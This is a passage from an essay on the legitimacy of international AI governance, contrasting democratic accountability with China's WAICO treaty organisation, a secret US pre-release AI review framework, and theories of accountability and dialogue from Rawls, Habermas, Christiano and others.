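The EU's own ratification of the convention illustrates an accountability chain, in which citizens control their government and governments control an international body. Citizens elect the European Parliament, which approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. A voter who disliked the convention could find out how each party had voted and act on that at the next election.

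### The accountability chain argument

The main argument against rule-making by BRICS and similar coalitions is that this chain is missing in many of their member states:

1. Rules are legitimate only if the people under them can hold the rule-makers to account.
2. People hold the makers of international rules to account through their governments.
3. Many governments in these coalitions do not answer to their people.
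4. The coalitions' rules therefore lack legitimacy.

If hospitals in Brazil and China followed the same BRICS rule on medical AI, a Brazilian nurse could vote against the president whose diplomats negotiated it and the members of Congress who approved it. A Chinese nurse couldn't vote out any national leader, so if the rule harmed her patients, she would have no comparable way to hold anyone accountable.

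Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is too broad, because the argument shows only that the rule lacks legitimacy for people whose governments do not answer to them. The Brazilian nurse's chain of accountability is intact whatever happens in China. How many people are in her position depends heavily on India. The eleven BRICS countries have about 4 billion inhabitants, and roughly 7 per cent of them live in Brazil and South Africa, the two members that the V-Dem Institute classes as democracies. If India also counts, because its voters do remove governments, the share rises to about 44 per cent.

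### Accountability without elections

People can hold rule-makers to account without voting. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not. They list seven mechanisms that can work in world politics, which has no global electorate. The examples below apply these mechanisms to an imaginary AI testing body.

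| Mechanism | Who applies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors | The director dismisses an official who altered test results |
| Supervisory | Member states | Governments refuse to renew the body's mandate |
| Fiscal | Funders | A donor withholds money until auditors see the accounts |
| Legal | Courts | Judges annul a rule that exceeds the treaty |
| Market | Customers and investors | Hospitals stop buying products that the body has certified |
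| Peer | Similar organisations | Other testing institutes reject its results |
| Public reputational | The press and public | Journalists expose a conflict of interest |

A coalition of autocracies could use most of these, and hierarchy, supervision and funding would work much as they do elsewhere. A body without elected members can therefore still be under some control.

Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who is entitled to hold power to account: the people it affects, or those who delegated it. Member governments delegate power to an international body, so its officials can be fully accountable to them and not at all to the people affected by its rules, such as patients. The most useful mechanisms for patients are courts, markets and publicity, which depend on independent judges, real alternatives and a free press. Autocracies tend to restrict judges and journalists, though foreign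 judges and journalists can do some of the same work.

Requiring that people be able to remove their rule-makers also sets a standard that no international body meets. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, argued in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) that such bodies are better understood as systems of bargaining among officials, and that popular control over them is unlikely ever to be strong. A Canadian voter can help remove a prime minister but has almost no influence over the wording of an OECD recommendation on AI. The problem has grown as AI governance has expanded. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities.

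Critics of the coalitions can avoid this difficulty by requiring only that people have some effective way to challenge the rules, with stronger means of challenge for more powerful bodies, as in Scherz's scheme. Western-led bodies usually meet this standard better than BRICS does, but they don't meet it automatically.

### Governments that consult but do not hold elections

China's government says it answers to its people. Its 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* describes a "whole-process people's democracy" in which officials consult the public before and after decisions. This claim has some substance in AI policy. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI and invited comments. The final version in July was noticeably milder, partly because it left out systems that companies do not offer to the public.

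In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls describes "decent" peoples who do not choose their government in free elections. A decent people must not be aggressive towards others and must respect basic human rights. Its government must also consult society's groups, allow their members to dissent, and reply conscientiously to their objections. Rawls thought liberal democracies should treat such peoples as equal members of international society and not pressure them to become liberal.

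If Rawls is right, a government can represent its people without elections, and critics should ask whether it consults the public, lets people object and answers their objections. Few unelected governments would meet this standard. In China, commenting on a draft regulation is safe enough, but campaigning against the ruling party can lead to prison, so officials never have to answer the most basic objections. Rawls used the term "benevolent absolutisms" for governments that respect human rights but give people no meaningful role in decisions. He did not count these as decent, so a rich monarchy that treats its citizens well but gives them no such role would not qualify.

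Cosmopolitan critics, including the political theorist Charles Beitz, object that Rawls gives peoples a moral standing that should belong to individuals. A dissenter in a decent society has a right to a reply, but if the reply is unconvincing, she can do nothing more. Rawls gives a good reason to negotiate with a decent government and respect its independence, but a weaker reason to think that its signature makes a rule legitimate for the dissenter.

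### Whose signature counts

Thomas Christiano defends the accountability chain more directly. He holds that international institutions draw legitimacy from fair agreement among highly representative states. He prefers this to a world parliament, partly because people have very unequal stakes in most global decisions. A country whose economy depends on a technology has more to lose than one that rarely uses it, and a simple headcount would not reflect that. Negotiations between states can allow for the difference, as long as no state is so poor or weak that it must accept whatever it is offered.

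Philip Pettit reaches a similar position from the idea of freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in another's life at will. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he argues that peoples with representative governments should create an international order in which neither other states nor international agencies can dominate them. He adds that these peoples should do what they productively can to help less fortunate peoples gain representative governments and join that order.

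Christiano and Pettit both support the claim that an unelected government's signature counts for less than an elected one's, but neither supports dismissing a coalition just because some of its members are autocracies. On Christiano's view, the signatures of Brazil and South Africa still count if those countries negotiated fairly. Pettit's concern about domination also applies to powerful democracies, since a country can dominate its neighbours while its own citizens are free.

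In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, apply a democratic standard to the global governance of AI. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They object to the common practice of judging AI governance only by its results, because that overlooks how decisions are made and who takes part. An unelected expert body may still have legitimate authority if it works within a mandate that people set democratically. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires.

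If that is correct, a coalition cannot justify its rules just by pointing to the clinics and classrooms its AI tools reach. But Erman and Furendal had mostly Western or universal bodies in mind, so a critic who uses their standard to reject BRICS must accept that it also counts against much of what democracies have built.

### A secret framework in a democracy

The United States shows how an elected government can keep AI rules from the people they affect. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable AI models for up to thirty days before release. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing system. Just Security noted that to create one lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or get Congress to pass a new one.

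Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, a leading American AI company. According to *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (National Law Review), an unpublished letter required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Access to Fable returned after nineteen days. During the suspension, OpenAI, a competitor, agreed to a government request to release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners first. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that a request from a government that has just cut off a competitor is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank hostile to Trump, but its account of the pressure on companies is plausible.

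Officials finished the framework around the start of August and did not publish it. That month Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request federal records. It sued on 1 September to enforce the request, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

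The 132 pages the government handed over that month revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government then refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the 30 October refusal letter, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), says the withheld records total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, a draft of the order, and messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

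The government's stated reasons for secrecy include national security, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and legal protection for internal advice. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the dangerous abilities that testers look for and the methods they use could help attackers or teach developers how to pass. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but argues that the government has solved this problem before. For decades it published the encryption strengths and hardware speeds that brought a product under export controls, and classified only its methods of assessment. A similar approach to AI would let companies and the public know which models the government reviews.

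The federal centre that tests AI models has also become less open. It has stopped publishing its safety research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Americans therefore could not properly hold the government to account for this framework, because they weren't allowed to read the rule and the people who chose the trusted partners did not have to explain their choices in public. A BRICS diplomat could fairly ask why this rule is more legitimate than one from an unelected government that publishes its text.

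Americans have ways to challenge the rule. The lawsuit forced the government to list each record it was withholding and give a legal reason, which a judge can reject. Senators wrote to the administration demanding information, members of Congress introduced bills, and journalists reported the refusal without going to prison. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November, so these remedies may fail. Most of them would not exist in a closed autocracy. Elections did not make this rule accountable, but democracy gives its opponents a realistic chance of changing it.

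None of this helps people outside the United States. The June letter cut off users in both democracies and autocracies, and their governments had no say. French President Emmanuel Macron complained that month that Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. An American court might eventually order the framework's release, but French voters still could not remove the officials who wrote it. The BRICS demand for a more equal say among states addresses an injustice that better democratic accountability inside the United States would not fix.

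### What exclusion does to the excluded

If a group of democracies accepts the accountability chain argument and keeps autocracies out of its AI body, it punishes people in the excluded countries for a lack of democracy they did not choose. They already have no vote at home, and now nobody from their country helps write the rules either. Those rules may still determine which AI systems they can buy, what their companies must prove to export software, and whether the tests include their languages.

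How much people lose when an unelected government represents them depends on the subject. Such a government often wants affordable AI tools, training for local engineers and good medical software in the local language, just as its people do. It has its own reasons, such as growth and stability, but the people still benefit. On these subjects an autocrat's delegate may represent the population reasonably well, and certainly better than foreign delegates who know nothing about it.

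On surveillance, censorship and policing, the interests of a government and its people can be opposed. A government that uses face recognition to identify protesters will argue for weak limits on face recognition, and its vote will count as their country's vote. Admitting that government to the negotiations gives the protesters a representative who is working against them. If the members must all agree, admitting it may also weaken protection for people in other countries.

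Defenders of exclusion could add that membership gives a regime prestige, and that the prospect of joining may encourage reform. It may have done so in countries that wanted to join the EU. But an AI body offers far less than the EU does, and a large autocracy can start its own organisation instead, with rules that suit its government. If many countries then join that organisation, democracies will lose influence over the rules without improving anyone's government.

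The Council of Europe's convention is a partial alternative. It was open for signature to non-European states that helped to draft it, and Japan, Canada and Uruguay have signed. Once it is in force, the Council can invite others, but only if all the existing parties agree. A government that joins must set up an independent domestic overseer, provide remedies and report on its progress, though it does not have to pass a formal test of its elections. People in an undemocratic member state could then demand that their government fulfil these duties. But such a government would find it difficult to fulfil them honestly, so the autocracies whose people most need the protection are probably the least likely to apply.

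## The World AI Cooperation Organization as a test case

China attached no such duties to membership of WAICO. A government can join regardless of how it treats its citizens, and then has the same vote as China. WAICO is therefore the clearest available test of whether states that share no commitment to democratic accountability can make AI rules that others have reason to follow. The organisation has not yet issued any rules, so the test is at an early stage.

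### From a declaration to a treaty

The idea for WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, singles out two of the declaration's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: states should respect one another's sovereignty in the use of AI, and the world should develop AI as a public good within the UN framework. The declaration also supported talks inside the UN about an international institution for AI, but WAICO, the institution China went on to create, is not a UN body.

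Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China published a thirteen-point action plan the same day, covering topics including data, energy use, safety, technical standards and training for developing countries. The plan's last point called for companies, researchers and others to take part in governance alongside governments. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, the senior Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

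No country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the proposal, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xi had taken the proposal to the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea in November 2025, and officials were still preparing the launch the following June, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more governments signed at the end of July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six used diplomats already posted to Beijing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

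That made 37 states. By 3 November Chinese officials counted 38 founding members, according to a state television report cited in IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). The officials said they were still working to turn the organisation into a functioning body.

WAICO's stated priorities had changed by the time of the signing. SESEC lists the priorities at signing as training and technology access for developing countries, a platform to match buyers with suppliers, and support for the UN. The list does not include drafting ethical guidelines, which Ma had put first.

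### Two ratifications and a threshold of three

Xi announced in July that WAICO had been established, but an organisation founded by treaty exists in law only when the treaty takes effect. Three ratifications are enough for that under Article 15, according to a commentary on the agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece.

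China ratified the agreement in early November, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved it. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China was the first to do so, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia followed on about 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, but it counts only once Russia notifies China, which keeps the treaty's records.

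The Russian accounting site Klerk.ru reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. It gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the date very probably applies only to the decree. No third ratification had become public by early December, so the treaty is probably not yet in force, though one more ratification could bring it into force within weeks.

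China ratified the WAICO agreement within four months of the signing, while the Council of Europe's AI convention took about twenty months to get its first ratification. WAICO has moved faster partly because the Chinese and Russian governments face fewer obstacles at home. Chinese voters directly elect only local assemblies, and each level of assembly chooses the next, up to the national legislature. The Russian government accepted the agreement by decree, without an act of parliament.

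Ratification is harder in Brazil and South Africa, where parliament normally has to approve a treaty that creates lasting commitments. Opposition members can ask what WAICO will cost and what it will do. This scrutiny is part of democratic accountability, and it takes time. If the third ratification comes from a government that does not need a contested vote, WAICO could start work before any democratic member's parliament has approved it.

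### Purposes and civilian scope

Article 2 sets out the purposes, which Magliveras summarises as making AI that centres on people and is available to all, widening cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrowing the gap in access to AI, and dealing with its risks together. Few governments would object to any of these. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian uses and lists its functions:

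- match supply with demand among the members;
- help countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI;
- align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperate on research and on an open-source ecosystem, in which developers publish their models or code for others to reuse;
- promote global governance of AI that converges with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

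Only the clause on aligning rules and standards could turn WAICO into a rule-maker. The others describe a service organisation. Suppose Lesotho's agriculture ministry wants software that recognises diseased maize from a photograph. The ministry might find a Chinese or Brazilian developer through the matching function, and its staff might learn to run the program through the training function. Neither service would subject Lesotho's farmers to a new rule. But if the members agreed on a common test for farm software, the ministry might have to turn down a program that failed it, and a rule negotiated by officials from 38 countries would then affect the farmers.

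Magliveras suggests that WAICO could go further and adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN, which has no plans for an AI treaty of its own, could hardly ignore them. This is possible but speculative. An international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, and verbs such as "align", "coordinate" and "promote" are a weak basis for binding rules. The members would probably need to state this power clearly before a sceptical government accepted it.

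### Organs, entry, money and exit

Article 5 establishes two organs, a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Under Article 6, the Council elects a chairperson at its annual session, with attention to fair geographical spread. Magliveras points out that the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, so the Council's rules will presumably do so. The Council may also create subsidiary bodies and working groups.

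Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application, so existing members keep some control over who joins. This is still a much lower barrier than a values test. The Council can also admit observers, which SESEC describes as non-member states and intergovernmental organisations.

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale that draws on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency whose members belong to one of ten contribution classes or to an extra class for the least developed countries. The Council may adjust the scale for a country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, and it can accept money from companies, individuals, international organisations and other governments if the Council agrees and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes.

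These funding sources can bias the organization's decisions even though members have equal votes. Suppose the annual budget is $20 million, members' dues bring in $5 million, and the host government gives the rest. Each member still has one vote in the Council, but the director plans next year's programme knowing that the host could withdraw three-quarters of its funding. In Grant and Keohane's terms, fiscal accountability would run mainly to the host. Revenue from projects could also distort decisions, because if the Secretariat earns money when members sign deals, it has a reason to recommend a deal even when the buyer would do better without it. The condition that gifts must not distort the organization's purposes could guard against some of this, but the Council will decide whether a gift breaks that condition, and it has an interest in accepting the money.

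A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes. This easy exit strengthens the argument from state consent, since a government can choose each year whether to stay. The option to leave protects citizens only if their government would act on their complaints.

### The missing routes for citizens

WAICO has only two organs, both answering to governments, and no court, parliamentary assembly or independent inspectorate. Its observer rule does not cover campaign groups, trade unions or professional bodies. A company can give money to WAICO under Article 9, but a patients' association has no comparable right to attend its meetings. The Council could invite either to join a working group without amending the treaty, but such groups could attend only as long as the members allowed it. China's July 2025 action plan had called for wider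 participation.

The provisions that Magliveras describes also contain no duty to follow WAICO's guidelines, report on national practice or accept inspections. The continuing obligation he names is to pay annual contributions. The woman whose housing claim a city's software wrongly rejected would therefore gain no remedy from her government's membership. Under the Council of Europe's convention, she should at least be able to complain to an authority with power to act.

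By Scherz's standard, these gaps matter little while WAICO only offers training, but they become serious if the Council starts to align rules on sensitive subjects. If it adopted a non-binding guideline allowing the police to use face recognition in public places without a court's permission, an interior minister could still cite it as the international standard when critics objected, and a state-owned bank could make it a condition of a loan for camera equipment. The people on camera would have had no say in the guideline and would have nowhere to contest it.

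Publishing the Council's votes, drafts and accounts would help, because foreign journalists and researchers could then criticise them. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions any duty to publish these records. The Council will adopt its own procedural and financial rules, which may settle whether it has to publish them.

### How many votes carry a decision

Under Article 7, the Council must first seek consensus. If it cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. Both thresholds must be rounded up to whole members, because 17 out of 26 is only 65 per cent.

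The quorum is two-thirds of the members, so 26 of the 38 must attend. If exactly 26 attend and all vote, a two-thirds majority is 18 votes, or 47 per cent of the membership. As the membership grows, the smallest share that can decide when nobody abstains approaches two-thirds of two-thirds, or about 44 per cent.

Abstentions can further lower the number of votes needed. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" refers only to members that vote for or against, and WAICO may well adopt the same practice. A member that attends and abstains would then count toward the quorum but not toward the vote total. If 13 of the 26 abstain, 13 votes remain and nine are enough. A government with doubts about a proposal should therefore vote against it or stay away, since abstaining makes it easier to pass.

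| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if half of that quorum abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 18 | 9 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that any 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision and that, with three members, a single vote in favour would be enough. But 13 of 20 votes is just short of two-thirds, so 13 would be enough only if one of the 20 members present abstained. With three members and two present, a single vote could carry a proposal only if the other member abstained, because a vote against would make a tie and the proposal would fail.

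His worry still holds after the correction. If China, Russia and one more state bring the treaty into force, any two of them could legally take decisions for an organisation that 38 governments have signed up to. Those decisions might include the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, and states that ratified later would inherit them. A larger Council could change them only by consensus or with two-thirds of the votes. The risk would be much smaller if the first members left such decisions until most signatories had ratified.

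The rule helps small states because it gives no member a veto. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend largely on its financial share, and the United States alone can block the most important decisions. In WAICO, China's vote counts the same as Lesotho's. When all 38 members attend, any 13 can stop a proposal, either by voting against it or by leaving so that the quorum fails. On paper, this is closer to equality among states than the Security Council or the Fund. But a government that owes China money, or hopes for a Chinese data centre, may be reluctant to help block a proposal that China supports.

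### Members, by the kind of government they have

SESEC names 37 members: sixteen in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. A thirty-eighth has been publicly announced without being named. The 37 have about 3.3 billion inhabitants, roughly 40 per cent of the world's population. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate of nearly half, which is a little high.

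The table groups them by whether voters can replace the national government.

| Form of government | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voters have a realistic chance of replacing the government | Brazil, Dominica, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | 9 |
| The country holds elections, but those in power control or distort them | Algeria, Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Georgia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mozambique, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela | 20 |
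| Voters have no contested choice of government | Brunei, China, Cuba, Laos, Myanmar, Oman, Sudan, Vietnam | 8 |

Some of these placements are debatable, and the V-Dem Institute has a stricter count. It does not class Indonesia as a democracy (Nord et al.), although Indonesia elected a new president in a contested vote in 2024. V-Dem does not rate Brunei or Dominica. By its measure, WAICO probably has at most seven democracies, which hold about one in eight people in its member countries. Adding Indonesia raises the share to about one in five.

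On either count, the democracies cannot block a decision if every member votes, because blocking takes 13 votes and they have seven to nine. Twenty-eight members in the other two groups could therefore adopt a guideline that every democracy opposed. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption against bodies that lack the ongoing consent of democratic states does not apply to WAICO as a whole, since several democracies have signed. It could apply to a guideline adopted over their objections, especially if it began to affect people in those democracies.

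None of the 37 signatories belongs to the OECD or the G7, and the United States, Japan and every EU country are absent. The absences among non-Western states are more revealing. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. India is also the only one of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's ten members that has not signed. In Southeast Asia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines have not signed.

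India does not seem to object to AI diplomacy simply because Moscow or Beijing leads it. In November 2026 it voted for a Russian resolution on AI in a UN General Assembly committee, which passed by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Rivalry with China more likely explains India's absence from WAICO. Soldiers from the two countries fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and India, which hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, wants to speak for developing countries itself. Its absence weakens WAICO's claim to represent the global South, because India's 1.4 billion people would raise the organisation's share of the world's population to well over half.

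### A seat, a set of norms or a marketplace

On the most favourable reading, WAICO gives poorer states a say they have not had. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Xi described the organisation as a response to the global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution. Xinhua also reported that Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova expected it to secure equal rights and opportunities for states.

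These speakers were guests, sponsors or members, and Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, so their praise is weak evidence. The voting rule is better evidence because it gives Togo a formal power that no OECD text has given it. But this argument is about governments, and whether Togolese citizens gain anything depends on how far their minister shares their interests.

Critics see WAICO as a way to spread norms that favour states over individuals. Magliveras cites a Carnegie Endowment paper by A. Basu as suggesting that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. In 2024 ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argued more broadly that China spreads its model of internet control along with the equipment and training it provides through the Digital Silk Road, the technological side of the Belt and Road. Its cases included Cambodia and Malaysia, both now WAICO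 members. The agreement gives the critics some support, since SESEC reports that it upholds national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and governments often use such phrases to resist outside criticism of their human rights record.

Wording alone cannot settle the question. The Russian resolution of November 2026 calls for respect for human rights at every stage of work with AI, and North Korea co-sponsored it. WAICO's purposes include safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Governments that intend to honour those words can cite them, but others can ignore them just as easily.

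Others expect WAICO mostly to organize training courses and technology deals. This view fits its stated priorities best. Guo, the Chinese spokesman, said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the global South, and SESEC compares its pattern to the Belt and Road. If this view is right, much of the dispute over WAICO's authority is premature.

A marketplace can still produce norms without a vote. Suppose Zambia's hospitals buy Chinese diagnostic software through WAICO, train their staff on it and store patients' scans in its format. Five years later, switching to a rival product would mean retraining staff and converting every old scan. Zambia's health ministry would have a strong reason to adopt the Chinese format as the national standard, even if the Council had never recommended it. SESEC raises this possibility when it asks whether WAICO's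 openness will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. American cloud companies create the same dependence when they sell to foreign hospitals, but without an intergovernmental body's approval.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

The Council's early conduct will help show whether poorer members have a say. If they do, some of them will propose texts, amend Chinese drafts and occasionally win a vote that China loses. Unanimous approval of drafts written in Beijing would be weak evidence that they don't, since diplomats often settle disagreements before a meeting. If drafts are published, the changes between a text's first and last versions would be a better measure of influence than the final vote. The nationality of the Secretariat's senior staff and China's share of the budget would help explain how much influence poorer members have.

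UN votes offer a way to test whether WAICO shapes its members' positions. It would be better to compare how members' and non-members' votes change over time than to count how often members vote with China, because governments that already agreed with China were more likely to join. Suppose that Vietnam, a member, voted with China on 80 per cent of AI resolutions before joining and 90 per cent afterwards, while Thailand, which did not join, went from 70 to 80. Both rose by ten points, so membership probably made no difference. If Thailand had stayed at 70, WAICO would be a plausible cause of Vietnam's change. The General Assembly adopts only a few AI resolutions a year, so this comparison will need several years of votes and more than one pair of countries.

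The contracts are the most important evidence for testing the marketplace reading. China is by far the largest AI producer among the members, so Chinese companies would win most deals even on a fair platform. Better signs of fairness are whether buyers saw competing offers, whether suppliers from outside the membership could bid, and whether buyers can take their data and leave. A platform that lists Brazilian, Indian and European open-source systems next to Chinese ones would give poorer countries a wider choice than they have today.

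A guideline on a subject where governments and their people have opposing interests, such as police use of face recognition, would be the hardest test. It would show whether the Council asks for independent oversight and a remedy for people the software misidentifies, and whether the members with elected governments voted for it.

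## Whether rules made without dialogue can be legitimate

Before WAICO's Council votes on a proposal, its members must try to reach consensus, so they have to discuss it with one another. They have no duty to discuss it with governments that stayed out or with the people who would live under the result. Officials drafted the OECD's AI principles with advice from companies, trade unions and academics, but countries outside the OECD had no seat on the council that adopted them.

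### Dialogue with whom

People who complain that AI rules lack dialogue may mean any of three kinds. The first is between members of the body making the rules, whose delegates exchange drafts, object and bargain. The second is with governments that have not joined but whose companies or citizens the rules will affect. The third is between governments and the people a rule affects, such as patients, workers or borrowers, or groups that speak for them.

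Suppose twenty states agree that their banks may use only approved AI programs to decide who gets a loan. Their delegates could argue over the wording for two years without ever speaking to a neighbouring country whose software company is about to lose its customers, or to the people the approved programs turn down.

China and BRICS mainly accuse Western-led bodies of neglecting outside states by writing a text among like-minded states and then inviting everyone else to adopt it, while Western governments and rights groups mainly accuse non-Western coalitions of neglecting the people their rules affect. Both accusations are largely correct.

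Dialogue between members is less openly disputed, though each camp is suspicious of the other. Critics of WAICO expect drafts written in Beijing to pass unchanged. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by the German internet registry DENIC, reports that many developing countries, particularly in Africa, regard the Global Partnership on AI as an instrument dominated by Western states. The OECD replies that its instruments are open to these countries.

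### The argument that legitimate rules need dialogue

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known version of this argument. Under the discourse principle in his *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. In such a discourse, all relevant speakers may take part, anyone may question any claim, and people change their minds because of reasons, not threats or bribes.

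The word "could" seems to let a thoughtful official work out alone what others would accept, but Habermas thinks this is a poor substitute for real discussion because people understand their own needs better than the official does. Suppose a ministry requires poor families to prove their identity by fingerprint to collect free grain, and its officials sincerely believe that everyone could agree to this. Bricklayers and farm workers, whose fingertips are often too worn for a scanner to read, could have corrected the officials if they had been consulted.

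Habermas developed the principle mainly for states, where parliaments and elections can turn discussion into law. No equivalent institutions exist globally. In *The Postnational Constellation* (1998), he suggested that democratic procedures draw legitimacy from voting and also from open deliberation that people can reasonably expect to produce acceptable results. An international body without voters might therefore earn some legitimacy by opening its discussions.

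Jens Steffek, a German political scientist, applied these ideas to international bodies in *The Legitimation of International Governance* (2003). He argued that their legitimacy depends on whether people accept the reasons given for their goals, principles and procedures. Governments must first justify a rule to one another, and the justification must then convince a wider public.

The first half of this account suits a coalition of mixed political systems, because its members can accept the same reason even if their constitutions differ. Brazil and Vietnam can agree that hospitals should not buy software that misses a third of tumours. Having to give reasons also constrains governments somewhat, since no delegate can openly defend a surveillance rule by saying it will help the ruling party stay in power.

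The second half is much harder for autocracies, because people's silence does not show that they accept a justification if they risk prison for rejecting it. Steffek's account therefore requires each member to let people openly reject its justifications, even if members share no commitment to elections. This norm is narrower than democratic accountability, but several WAICO members would fail it too.

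A simpler argument starts from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that, taken literally, this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Nobody can tell who a decision affects until they know which options are being considered, and if every possible option counts, almost any decision could affect almost anyone.

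Some theorists avoid this by giving a say only to people whom a rule binds. The EU's AI Act binds a Kenyan company that sells software in Europe. It does not bind a Kenyan worker who labels data for a European company, though she may lose her job if the company drops a product because of the Act. It seems wrong to ignore her, but excessive to give her a vote on European law. The most plausible form of the argument for dialogue is therefore that outsiders who stand to lose a lot are owed a chance to object and a serious reply, even if they have no right to decide.

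### The argument that they do not

Many accepted rules were made with little dialogue. The Universal Postal Union sets the rules for international mail, and most people who post a letter abroad have never had or wanted a say in them. Their governments consented to the rules, and their letters get delivered. A defender of WAICO could make the same argument for a common file format for medical scans.

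For narrow technical rules this is a good argument, and Scherz's lowest level of power requires no participation either. It weakens as the subject becomes more sensitive, because people then disagree about what counts as "good results." A program that flags likely benefit fraud may save a treasury millions but also cut off people who did nothing wrong, and the officials who count the savings may never hear from them. Consent also justifies a rule only to those who gave it, so the consent of WAICO's members does not justify a rule to Thailand if Thai exporters have to follow it.

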